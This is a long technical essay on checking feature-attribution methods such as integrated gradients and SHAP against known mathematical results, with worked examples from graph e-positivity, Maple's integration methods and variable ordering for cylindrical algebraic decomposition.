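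PseudoElliptic requires a radical function, which raises the same difficulty. A root symbol can apply to the variable, as in √x, or be part of a constant, as in √2. A researcher could compute the whole condition and add it to the classifier's input, but this would change the classifier under study. It is simpler to look for a single symbol that violates the condition whenever it is applied to x.

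Two inputs may also carry the same information, so either could receive the credit. For example, a graph has a triangle-free complement exactly when its independence number (the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them) is at most two. A classifier given both this number and the count of triangles in the complement might rely on one and ignore the other. If it uses both, each could rank below a less important input that has no duplicate. Merging equivalent inputs before training avoids the problem. Otherwise, the prediction should be about the combined score of all the inputs that carry the information.

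### Rediscovering a theorem about e-positivity

*How to use deep learning to identify sufficient conditions and make conjectures* (Aliniaeifard and Li, 2025) applied attribution to connected graphs on nine vertices. It described each graph by 44 invariants, properties that do not depend on how the vertices are labeled, such as the number of edges. A neural network trained to predict e-positivity from these invariants reached 94.3% accuracy.

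They then trained a network with a heavy penalty for false positives, because a condition meant to guarantee e-positivity is refuted by a single graph that meets it without being e-positive, but not by e-positive graphs that fail to meet it. Every graph this network accepted was e-positive (100% precision), but its accuracy fell to 66.4%. Its errors were all e-positive graphs that it rejected, about a third of all the graphs.

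Aliniaeifard and Li ranked the invariants by gradient saliency, a score based on how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. The ranking and further exploration of the data led them back to the theorem about triangle-free complements. They report that an earlier framework by Davies and colleagues, designed to find exact conditions, had not led to known theorems on this problem.

They had chosen e-positivity because they could compare their findings with established results. If they had first turned the theorem into a prediction, they would have predicted that the absence of triangles in the complement raises the output. Their saliency scores could not have tested this, because the scores average the absolute values of the gradients, which discards the sign. An invariant that lowers the output ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. The rediscovery is good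 evidence that such rankings can guide mathematicians towards relevant features, but weaker evidence that the network had learned the theorem.

Aliniaeifard and Li also argue that e-positivity is more sensitive to continuous invariants than to discrete ones, since the six highest-ranked invariants were continuous. This argument depends on whether they standardised the inputs by rescaling every invariant to the same spread before training. They mention batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, but not standardisation of the inputs. Without standardisation, saliency depends on the units. For example, a nine-vertex graph has at most 36 edges, so its density, the fraction of possible edges that are present, is its edge count divided by 36. The two carry the same information, but the same dependence produces a gradient 36 times as large when the input is density. Continuous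 invariants are often fractions or averages with a narrow range, so they could rank highest for this reason alone. The notebooks and data are public, so anyone could repeat the ranking with standardised inputs.

The four conjectures drawn from the ranking are less affected by this problem because they concern stochastic orderings. An invariant is stochastically larger in one group of graphs than in another if, for every threshold, the share of graphs whose value exceeds it is at least as large in the first group as in the second. Changing the units does not affect whether this holds for e-positive graphs compared with the rest.

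The project also produced a new result that later classifiers could be checked against. Dahlberg and colleagues had studied graphs that are claw-free and also claw-contractible-free, meaning that merging the ends of edges never turns them into a claw. They found infinitely many such graphs that are not e-positive, but conjectured that all connected ones with 10 or 11 vertices are. Aliniaeifard and Li confirmed this by computation. The two properties are therefore a proven sufficient condition for e-positivity when a classifier is trained on connected graphs of those sizes, but not when it is trained on graphs of every size.

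### A prediction for Maple's Trager method

Trager is a good method for testing a prediction about single symbols. Its perfect guard rejects every formula that is not a radical algebraic function, which is roughly one built from x and constants using arithmetic and roots. A formula containing a sine or logarithm of x therefore fails. Barket and colleagues published symbol scores only for Risch, so a reader can still record a prediction for Trager without having seen its scores. The entries below could also be used for other methods.

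| Entry | Prediction for Trager |
|---|---|
| Fact and its kind | Proven failure condition: Trager fails on every formula that is not a radical algebraic function. |
| Named features | Symbols for exponential, logarithmic, trigonometric and hyperbolic functions and their inverses, when applied to an expression containing x. The symbol in ln(2) does not count. |
| Inputs to examine | Test formulas with at least one named symbol and a root of an expression containing x, but without abs. |
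| Check on the labels | Trager succeeds on none of these formulas. |
| Predicted sign and rank | The named symbols in a formula have a negative combined score, and one of them has the lowest score of all the symbols. |
| No prediction | The scores of root symbols, and all scores in formulas without a named symbol. |
| Attribution method | Layer integrated gradients with 50 steps and the default baseline, applied to the output before its conversion to a probability. |
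| Result that counts as disagreement | The predicted sign or rank is wrong in more than 10% of the formulas that the classifier labels correctly. |
| Date and scores already seen | The date of the record; scores for Risch only. |

Requiring each formula to contain a root makes the test harder to pass by accident. Without a root, the classifier might predict failure because nothing in the formula suggests Trager, and no symbol would need a negative score. Roots have no predicted score because Trager fails on most of the formulas that pass its guard.

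The choice of output matters because Trager rarely succeeds. It integrates roughly 3,000 of the test formulas, about one in twenty, so the classifier may already give the baseline a probability close to zero. A formula's scores add up to its output minus the baseline's, so on the probability scale their total could then be only slightly negative. The output before conversion to a probability has no lower limit, so the total can be much more negative there.

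The 10% threshold is a matter of judgement, but it must be fixed before anyone computes the scores. The check on the labels should also come first, and it requires only the published data. If Trager succeeds on any of the selected formulas, the labels, the selection or the interpretation of the guard is wrong, and the prediction must be corrected before the scores can test it.

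## Computing the scores and checking the method where the answer is known

The prediction for Trager specifies an attribution method, a baseline and the output to explain, because each of these can change the scores even when the classifier stays the same. A model with two inputs is enough to show how:

F(a, b) = sigmoid(2 − 3a + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose F is the predicted probability that an algorithm succeeds on a formula. The input a is 1 if the formula contains a symbol on which the algorithm provably fails, and 0 otherwise. The input b is defined the same way for a harmless symbol. A formula with both symbols has F(1, 1) = 0.5, and one with neither has F(0, 0) = 0.881.

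### Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

The gradient saliency of a feature xᵢ is the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, or its absolute value, evaluated at the input. At (1, 1) the sigmoid has a slope of 0.25, so the signed saliency is −3 × 0.25 = −0.75 for a and +0.25 for b.

A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can be close to zero for a feature that decides the outcome. A classifier that had learned the theorem more firmly might compute sigmoid(6 − 12a). Its output would drop from 0.998 to 0.002 when the bad symbol appeared, but the gradient at a = 1 would be only −0.03, because the curve is almost flat there. This problem, called saturation, is another reason to explain the value before the sigmoid, 6 − 12a, whose gradient is −12 everywhere. Saturation can also mislead in larger networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that, at the end of training, a gradient-based estimate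 of each network component's importance was negatively correlated with the measured effect of changing that component.

Integrated gradients reduces the problem by averaging the gradient over a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The path from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). At each point, the derivative for a is −3 times the slope of the sigmoid, and the derivative for b equals the slope. Along the path, 2 − 3a + b falls from 2 to 0 while the output falls by 0.381, so the average slope is 0.381/2 = 0.190. The score is therefore −0.571 for a and +0.190 for b.

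These scores add up to −0.381, which is F(1, 1) − F(0, 0). This property, called completeness, always holds for exact integrals. By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes along the path is the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ over all features, so integrating it gives the total change.

Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey. A single step taken at the input would give −0.75 and +0.25, which add up to −0.5 instead of −0.381, so one step is too few. But a correct total doesn't show that the method has divided the credit well. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) point out in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that every smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same total. Bending the path can only move credit between features, and only when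 features interact in the model.

For a formula, the path has to run through the embeddings. In the Maple classifiers, the symbol at position t becomes a vector eₜ of 128 numbers, and the baseline supplies another vector e′ₜ for the same position. The score of the symbol adds up the contributions of all the coordinates k:

score(t) = Σₖ (eₜₖ − e′ₜₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂eₜₖ (e′ + α(e − e′)) dα

The scores of all positions again add up to the change in output. However, most points on the path are mixtures of vectors, and these mixtures do not correspond to any symbol. The classifier was not trained on such mixtures, so its gradients there may mean little.

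The baseline is also harder to interpret than for a yes-or-no input. A default of zero could mean a vector of zeros or the vector for the symbol numbered zero in the vocabulary, which might be padding or a real operator. Anyone who repeats the Maple study should record which of these the default was.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a model with d features, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature i is

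φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect over all orders of arrival.

In this example, a and b can be added in only two orders. If an absent input is set to 0, a changes the output by 0.269 − 0.881 = −0.612 when it is added first and by 0.5 − 0.953 = −0.453 when it is added second, an average of −0.532. For b, the changes are +0.072 and +0.231, an average of +0.151. The total is −0.381, the same as for integrated gradients with this baseline, but the two methods divide it differently between a and b.

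Calculating the values exactly requires the output for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each new feature. The 44 graph invariants in the e-positivity study form about 17.6 trillion sets. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the values. One version, KernelSHAP, evaluates a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Another, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly.

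### How the baseline can create or remove a match

| Method | Baseline | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | None | −0.750 | +0.250 | No fixed meaning |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | −0.571 | +0.190 | −0.381 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | −0.532 | +0.151 | −0.381 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | +0.231 | +0.231 |

With the baseline (1, 0), the bad symbol is present in both the baseline and the input, so its score is zero. The scores still describe the model correctly, but they no longer match the theorem. An expert who wrongly believed that b was the decisive symbol would now see support for that belief, because b has the highest score.

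The baseline can also reverse the sign of a score. If *a* counted the occurrences of the bad symbol and the baseline had two, an input with one would be an improvement on the baseline, and *a* would score about +0.36.

This affects the prediction about triangle-free complements. The theorem implies a positive score for the number of triangles in a graph's complement when that number is zero. But if the baseline is also zero, a common default, the score is exactly zero for every graph the theorem covers, however well the classifier has learned the theorem. Testing the prediction therefore requires a baseline graph with triangles in its complement.

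A baseline for testing a theorem should therefore differ from the input only in the feature the theorem names. For the absolute value function, a natural choice is the same formula with |x| replaced by x, since the scores then explain only the difference the theorem is about. A blank baseline changes every symbol at once, so the score for abs depends on how abs interacts with all the other symbols.

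Using several baselines also helps. In Kavak and Wachinger's tests on images, averaging over random baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures, ahead of methods that use a second neural network to generate paths. Most of the benefit came from changing the baseline rather than the path. Random baselines are less suitable if many of them contain the named symbol, because the symbol gets little or no credit when compared with those baselines.

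### Units

Gradient saliency depends on the units each feature is measured in, as with a graph's edge count and its density. Recording a in hundredths would shrink its gradient at the same input from −0.75 to −0.0075, and b would rank far above it.

Integrated gradients is unaffected, because the distance from the baseline grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. Shapley values don't change either, because they depend only on the model's outputs. However, both depend on what the baseline represents. Standardising a feature moves zero to the feature's average, so a baseline of zero then stands for a typical input instead of an empty one.

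### Correlated features

Symbols that always occur together raise the same problem as two graph invariants that carry the same information, because either can receive the credit. If a and b mark the presence (1) or absence (0) of two symbols and are equal in all the data, classifiers that compute a, b, (a + b)/2 and 2a − b make the same predictions. With a baseline of (0, 0), their scores for an input with both symbols are (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (2, −1). Depending on chance in training, a symbol may therefore get all the credit, half of it or even a negative score, and only the combined score of 1 is the same for all four classifiers.

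*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this as a theorem, with a four-line proof and a version checked in the proof assistant Lean. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete (ordering every pair of features). If one good model relies more on feature a and another relies more on feature b, a faithful ranking has to change between them, so it isn't stable. Declaring a tie avoids the contradiction, but then the ranking isn't complete. A researcher who wants to compare a ranking with a theorem should therefore retrain the classifier several times and see whether the order of correlated features persists.

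Shapley values require another choice, which is how to treat an absent feature. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 if a formula contains a and 0 otherwise, and half of all formulas contain both a and b while the rest contain neither. If we replace an absent feature with values drawn independently from the data, a gets 0.5 and b gets 0 for a formula with both. If we instead use the expected output given the features that are present, each gets 0.25, because knowing b reveals a.

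Sarpong and Commey describe a long disagreement over which definition is better. The first definition gives zero to any feature the model ignores, so it is better suited to checking whether a classifier uses a named symbol. But it evaluates the classifier on impossible inputs, which here are formulas with one symbol but not the other.

### Suppressors

A feature can improve a model's predictions even if it is unrelated to the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal example, which with one sign changed is

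x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where the target is s, and s and d are independent.

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, although x₂ alone contains no information about s. Such a feature is called a suppressor because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

Suppose an algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of symbols in a formula, not counting numerical constants. A model receives the formula's total length x₁ and its number of constants x₂, so it has to compute x₁ − x₂. For a formula with four constants and ten other symbols, and a baseline of zeros, the scores are +14 for length and −4 for constants. An expert who knows that constants don't affect the running time might reject the −4 as a mistake by the attribution method, or conclude that the model has learned a shortcut. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the −4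 correctly reflects the subtraction, which the model needs to predict the running time perfectly.

In more realistic data, where the correction is imperfect, the suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large compared with that of the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues analyse two features with correlated noise, where only x₁ carries the signal. The ratio of x₂'s weight to x₁'s is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the noise correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the noise standard deviations of x₁ and x₂. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, x₂'s weight is about as large in magnitude as x₁'s.

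The problem affects most popular methods. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the scores for a two-feature example and finds that several methods give the suppressor non-zero importance. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP among those affected. They regard this as a defect because people usually take a high score to mean that the feature is associated with the target. But if the aim is to describe the model, a score of zero for x₂ would be false, because the model subtracts x₂.

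Removing features doesn't resolve the disagreement. Deleting x₂ from the model's input makes its predictions worse, so a removal test counts x₂'s high score as correct. But adding a constant to the formula raises x₁ and x₂ together and leaves the prediction unchanged. The model can therefore depend on x₂ as an input without depending on the constants in the formula, and a theorem about the algorithm is relevant only to the formula.

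An analyst can look for suppressors by checking whether each high-scoring feature is associated with the label on its own. If it isn't, a conflict between its score and the theorem is weaker evidence against the model. But some features are informative only in combination, and this check can mistake them for suppressors. For example, if a label depends on whether the sum of two numbers is even, the parity of either number alone may be unrelated to the label, even though both are needed to predict it.

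### Randomising the model's weights

If scores describe what a classifier has learned, they should change when someone replaces its weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018, together with a version that trains the model on shuffled labels. They found that guided backpropagation, which modifies the usual gradient calculation to suppress negative signals, produced similar-looking image explanations before and after randomisation. Its convincing-looking pictures therefore depended little on what the network had learned.

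According to Sarpong and Commey, plain gradients pass the test, while guided backpropagation and a related method, deconvolution, fail. They warn against treating such results as permanent properties of a formula, because the results also depend on the implementation, the network and the data. Haufe and colleagues describe a later controlled study that found a related bias, in which methods favoured visually striking parts of an image whether or not those parts had anything to do with the target.

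The test would be easy to run on the Maple classifier for the Risch algorithm. If abs often remained the most negative symbol when the weights were random, then its score would come partly from the baseline or the averaging. Averaging is a plausible cause because an average over few formulas varies more than one over many, so rare symbols are more likely to rank at the extremes.

Passing is weak evidence, though, because a method that produced meaningless scores that differed for every network would also pass. To check whether scores are correct, researchers need a model for which they know the right answer.

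### Benchmarks with a planted rule

A common approach is to invent a rule, use it to label artificial data, train a model on the data and check whether the scores recover the rule. Katakam (2026) did this with three tasks in *AGOP-IxG*. Each had 5,000 examples, 20 features and three classes, but only the first five or six features affected the labels. In the linear task, each class's score was a weighted sum of five features plus noise, and the label was the class with the highest score. In the interaction task, the class scores were x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄, again with noise.

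Katakam trained a neural network on each task and repeated everything with four random seeds. The table shows the average rank correlation between the computed scores and those implied by the rule, and the share of the total score that went to irrelevant features. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies a gradient by a matrix that amplifies the directions in which gradients are large across the training data and removes the others.

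| Method | Linear: rank correlation | Linear: share on irrelevant features | Interaction: rank correlation | Interaction: share on irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 6.6% | 0.534 | 40.2% |
| LIME | 0.696 | 17.2% | 0.230 | 62.9% |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 16.0% | 0.466 | 49.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 24.5% | 0.432 | 52.6% |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 29.9% | 0.431 | 53.6% |

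Every method put less of its score on irrelevant features than an even spread would, which is 75% in the linear task and 70% in the interaction task. LIME, which approximates the model with a linear one near the input, did well on the linear task but worst of all the methods on the interaction task.

The correlations understate how well the methods did, because no method could reach 1. In the linear task, the 15 irrelevant features tie because their true scores are all zero, but a method normally gives them 15 different scores. With the standard treatment of ties, even a method that ranked the five relevant features first and in the right order would have a correlation of only about 0.76. AGOP-IxG's 0.707 is close to that limit.

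A more serious problem is that the network may not have learned the rule. Katakam excluded wrong predictions because a network may use other features to reach them, but it can also use other features when its prediction is right. The networks for the two nonlinear tasks reached 100% accuracy on their training data and about 85% on new data. Because of the noise, some training labels contradicted the planted rule, so a network that fitted all of them must have learned something besides the rule, and it may well have used the irrelevant features to do so.

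Scores on those features may therefore be faithful. AGOP-IxG could even gain an advantage by filtering out dependence that the network really has. Katakam also ran a test on two real datasets, removing highly ranked features and retraining the model. AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset and third of five on the other, although the differences were small.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the labels from those that influence the trained model. They use the model's features as their reference and measure each feature's influence by changing the input. For images, they removed one part at a time, such as the beak or tail, from silhouettes of artificial birds and recorded the change in the network's output. The training data included birds with missing parts, so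 the altered images were not out of distribution.

The agreement score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the method distributes importance exactly as the measured effects do. On the silhouettes, no method scored above 0.38. On a table with three features, gradients scored 0.980, integrated gradients 0.642, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

The result for gradients is less impressive than it looks. In the table, the researchers measured each feature's importance by lowering it one level, a step of 0.01. The change in output after such a small step is, by definition, nearly proportional to the gradient. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP compared the input with a baseline of zero, so they measured something else. Setting each feature to zero instead might have changed the order of the methods.

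This problem also arises when researchers design the model themselves. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides models with known formulas and calculates the correct scores relative to a baseline, so its results are evidence about methods that use the same baseline. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) plants block shapes in images and adds correlated backgrounds that act as suppressors. It treats the shape's location as the correct answer, so a method scores lower if it marks the background as important, even though the network may use the background to correct for noise.

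### Compiled models

Another way to get a model with a known mechanism is to write the mechanism directly into its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that does this for transformers. The user writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Tracr turns operations on single positions into feed-forward layers, turns operations that combine positions into attention heads, and gives each variable its own dimensions. It then assembles the weights without training.

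One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are x. One layer marks each x with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0, and the next attention layer averages these marks. For the sequence xacx, the output at the last position is 0.5. With the baseline aaaa, whose output is 0, the correct scores are 0.25 for each x and 0 for the other symbols. Here the output is the sum of the positions' contributions, so the scores don't depend on the path.

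But with the baseline xxxx, whose output is 1, the correct scores are 0 for each x and −0.25 for a and c. The correct scores therefore depend on the choice of baseline, even when the model is completely known.

Lindner and colleagues suggested using compiled models to test gradient-based attribution. For the Risch case, a researcher could compile a program that outputs 0 if a formula contains abs and 1 otherwise, then apply layer integrated gradients with 50 steps and the same type of baseline as in the Maple study. On a formula with one abs, that symbol should receive all the attribution. If it doesn't, the method is unreliable for this kind of rule, and there is less reason to trust its scores for the trained classifier.

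Training a transformer on the outputs of the same program would not be an adequate substitute, because a trained network can produce the right outputs by a different method. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) describes how Weiss and colleagues, who created RASP, compared the attention patterns in their programs with those in transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied, and the patterns matched only partially for reversing a sequence.

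The same difference limits what compiled models can show. Lindner and colleagues say that their models are not necessarily realistic. A compiled network keeps its variables separate, while a trained one often mixes them. A compiled yes-or-no test may also be flat around an input, which makes its gradient zero there. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later collection of 86 programs whose compiled transformers are supposed to be more realistic. Its creators compressed each network while training it to respond to internal changes in the same way as the original. A method that succeeds on such models is more credible, but it may still fail on a trained classifier.

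### What the impossibility results rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what anyone can infer from the scores of attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

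Two models with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 are enough to show this. Let the models be F(x) = x and G(x) = 3x − 2x². Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of +1 for both. But increasing x slightly above 1 raises F and lowers G, so the score alone cannot show whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone must use only a feature's scores to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near the input, such as "increasing the feature raises the output" and "increasing the feature lowers it". For any decision rule, the lowest probability of a correct answer when the first claim is true and the lowest when the second is true add up to at most 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. The proof requires a baseline outside the region of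 interest and a class of models flexible enough to behave differently near the input than elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and their scores do reveal the effect of a change.

This is a worst case over all possible models, and the scores might work better on trained ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

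The theorem does not apply to gradients, because they do show the effect of a sufficiently small change. But *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves impossibility results for gradient explanations. Many of these results also apply to any explanation computable from the raw gradient.

Scores can still correctly divide the difference between an input and a baseline. The Trager prediction is about such a division, so a researcher can still test it. But the theorem rules out inferring from a negative score what the classifier would do if the symbol changed. The formal result assumes continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete ones with more than a few possible values, and a position in a formula can hold many symbols.

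They recommend running the model on changed inputs instead, which can take many runs when there are many possible changes. For ten continuous features, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms, provided that the output never changes faster than the input. Measuring the exact effect of removing one symbol takes only two runs. In the two-symbol example, removing the bad symbol from a formula that contains both raises the predicted probability from 0.5 to 0.953. None of the scores for a in the table equals this change of 0.453.

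## Measuring agreement: variable ordering for cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Scores from a method that passes these checks can then be compared with the theory. Some agreement can arise by luck, so the comparison needs a measure of agreement and a chance level, the value the measure would take if the scores were meaningless. Readers can work out both for a study in which Pickering and colleagues scored the inputs of classifiers that choose the order of variables for an algorithm called cylindrical algebraic decomposition. A mathematical analysis of the algorithm had already singled out one of those inputs.

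### Measures and chance levels

The simplest measure is the rank of the named feature. If n features are ordered at random, the named feature comes first with probability 1/n, so ranking first among 500 features is much stronger evidence of agreement than ranking first among 18.

When a theory names several features, researchers can compare that list with the one from an attribution method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describe measures for comparing two attribution methods. The table lists some of these measures, adapted to compare an attribution method with a theory.

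| Measure | What it records | Value for random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of a named feature | Its position among n features | In the top k with probability k/n |
| Top-k overlap | Share of the theory's k features that are among the k highest scores | k/n on average |
| Sign agreement | Share of named features with the predicted sign | 1/2 on average |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the predicted order | 1/2 on average |
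| Rank correlation | Similarity of two complete rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0 on average |

Rank correlation needs a complete ranking, which a theory rarely provides, while pairwise rank agreement needs only the pairs that the theory orders. Top-k overlap depends on k, so reporting several values of k is safer, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) does for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. Small overlaps also often occur by chance. With 18 features, two unrelated top-three lists share at least one feature 44% of the time.

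Chance levels can differ even within one study. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, examined models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. Biologists know a short pattern, or motif, that each protein binds to. Han and Kim measured how much of the motif the highest-scoring stretch of DNA covered. In a window of 512 letters, random scores would cover about 1.2% of a 6-letter motif and 4.3% of a 21-letter one. They therefore rescale the raw agreement s using its chance level π:

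corrected agreement = (s − π)/(1 − π).

This gives 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For the protein TBP, the raw agreement was 0.013 and the chance level was 0.053, so the corrected value is −0.042, and the scores provide no evidence that the model uses the motif. The chance level is higher than random positions would give because the motifs cluster near the middle of the window, so scores that merely favour the middle often hit them.

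A formula can therefore give the wrong chance level. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) argues for measuring the chance level, because a network's internal grid creates a pattern even in scores that carry no information about the input. The same study shows that overlap can be similar even when a region's contribution to the prediction differs greatly. The attribution maps of two heart-scan models overlapped the annotated ventricle at rates only 18% apart, but the ventricle accounted for about three times as much of the prediction in one model as in the other.

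The chance of at least one match also grows with the number of classifiers a researcher checks. Suppose that, even with meaningless scores, each of the 11 classifiers in the Maple study has a 1 in 5 chance of producing a top symbol that experts can explain afterwards. If the classifiers are independent, the probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.91. With a 1 in 20 chance for each classifier, the probability is still 0.43. To keep the overall risk of a false match at 5%, each classifier's risk would have to be below about 0.5%.

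Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous example, in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

### Why the order of variables matters

Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) takes a set of polynomials and divides space into regions, called cells, within which no polynomial changes sign. A program can then find out whether several inequalities can hold at once by testing just one point in each cell.

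The standard algorithm has two phases. Projection eliminates variables one at a time until only one is left. Lifting divides the line for that variable at the roots of the remaining polynomials, then brings back the other variables one by one, building a stack of cells above each existing cell.

The variable ordering can change how many cells a decomposition needs. *New heuristic to choose a cylindrical algebraic decomposition variable ordering* (del Río and England, 2022) gives the example of the polynomial x² − y. If the program eliminates y first, it does not need to divide the x-line, and it needs only three cells, which are the parabola and the regions above and below it. If it eliminates x first, it must divide the y-line at 0, where the parabola turns. It then needs one cell for y < 0, three for y = 0 and five for y > 0, or nine in total.

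Pickering and colleagues give a more extreme example:

x⁵ + 5x⁴ + 5x³ − 5x² − 6x − 2y.

Eliminating y first again gives 3 cells. For the other order they count 57, but the correct number is 59. The curve turns at four heights, which divide the y-line into five intervals and four points. The stacks above the intervals contain 3, 7, 11, 7 and 3 cells, and those above the points contain 5, 9, 9 and 5. In the worst case, the number of cells grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, but for some families of problems the right order avoids this growth completely.

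### The feature derived from theory

Del Río and England looked for a good order by analysing the maximum number of cells. They define the degree sum D of a variable as the sum of its highest powers in each of the polynomials. The polynomials can have at most D real roots between them in that variable, and these roots divide a line into at most D points and D + 1 intervals, or 2D + 1 pieces. Multiplying the values of 2D + 1 for all the variables gives an upper bound on the number of cells. Each D is calculated from the polynomials present at that variable's stage of the projection.

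Comparing the bound for every order is slow because it requires computing every possible projection. A faster heuristic, gmods, eliminates the variable with the lowest degree sum, then repeats this step with the projected polynomials. In the example with x⁵, the degree sum is 5 for x and 1 for y, so gmods correctly eliminates y first.

In the same paper, they suggested studying how much existing machine-learning classifiers used such measures. The degree sum had therefore been named as a feature before the SHAP study appeared, unlike the absolute value symbol in the Maple study. But they did not record a prediction of its rank, and both also co-wrote the SHAP study.

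### From 81 scores to one ranking

Pickering and colleagues studied problems with three variables, which have six possible orders. An existing procedure turned each problem into 81 numbers, 27 for each variable. It starts with a simple property of every term, such as the power of the variable. It then takes maximums, sums or averages, first within each polynomial and then across them. For the set {x₁x₂x₃ − 1, x₁² − x₂²x₃}, the highest powers of x₁ are 1 and 2, so its degree sum is 3. The degree sum of x₂ is also 3, but that of x₃ is only 2, the lowest, so gmods eliminates x₃ first.

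They trained four classifiers to predict the fastest variable order: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine and a small neural network. They then applied SHAP to 100 test problems, which took 10 seconds for the decision tree and almost 12 hours for the support vector machine.

A general heuristic cannot depend on which variable is named x₁, so they summed each feature's absolute scores over the three variables. This reduced the 81 features to 27. They also merged features that always put the variables in the same order, such as the sum and the average of the same values over all the polynomials, which differ only by a constant factor within each problem. This left 18 features.

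They combined the four classifiers' rankings using the Dowdall voting rule, which gives a feature 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. They preferred it to the better-known Borda count because a very low place in one ranking lowers a feature's total less.

The degree sum ranked first with 3.333 points, which requires three first places and one third place. The average degree ranked second with 2.167 points. It averages the power of a variable over the terms of each polynomial and then over the polynomials. No previous work had considered this feature relevant.

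If all 18 features were equally likely to win, the degree sum would come first with probability 1/18, or about 0.056. Its first place is somewhat weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because the merging favoured paired features. Nine of the 18, including the degree sum, are pairs whose scores the researchers added together, and the other nine are single features. If the 27 original scores were random, a pair would usually beat a single feature, and any given pair would have a chance between 1/18 and 1/9 of coming first. All nine pairs did finish in the top ten. In the neural network, however, the degree sum also ranked first before the merging.

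The three first places also don't count as separate matches, because the classifiers learned from the same problems and features, and a peculiarity of that data could affect all of their rankings.

### A good heuristic with low-scoring features

The ranking disagrees with an older piece of expert knowledge, a heuristic that Brown published in 2004. The heuristic eliminates the variable with the lowest maximum power. It breaks ties by comparing the highest total degree of any term that contains each variable, then the number of such terms. The SHAP vote ranks these three measures 11th, 18th and 8th. None is in the top six, but three features chosen at random would all miss the top six 27% of the time, so the vote agrees with Brown's choice of features no better than chance would.

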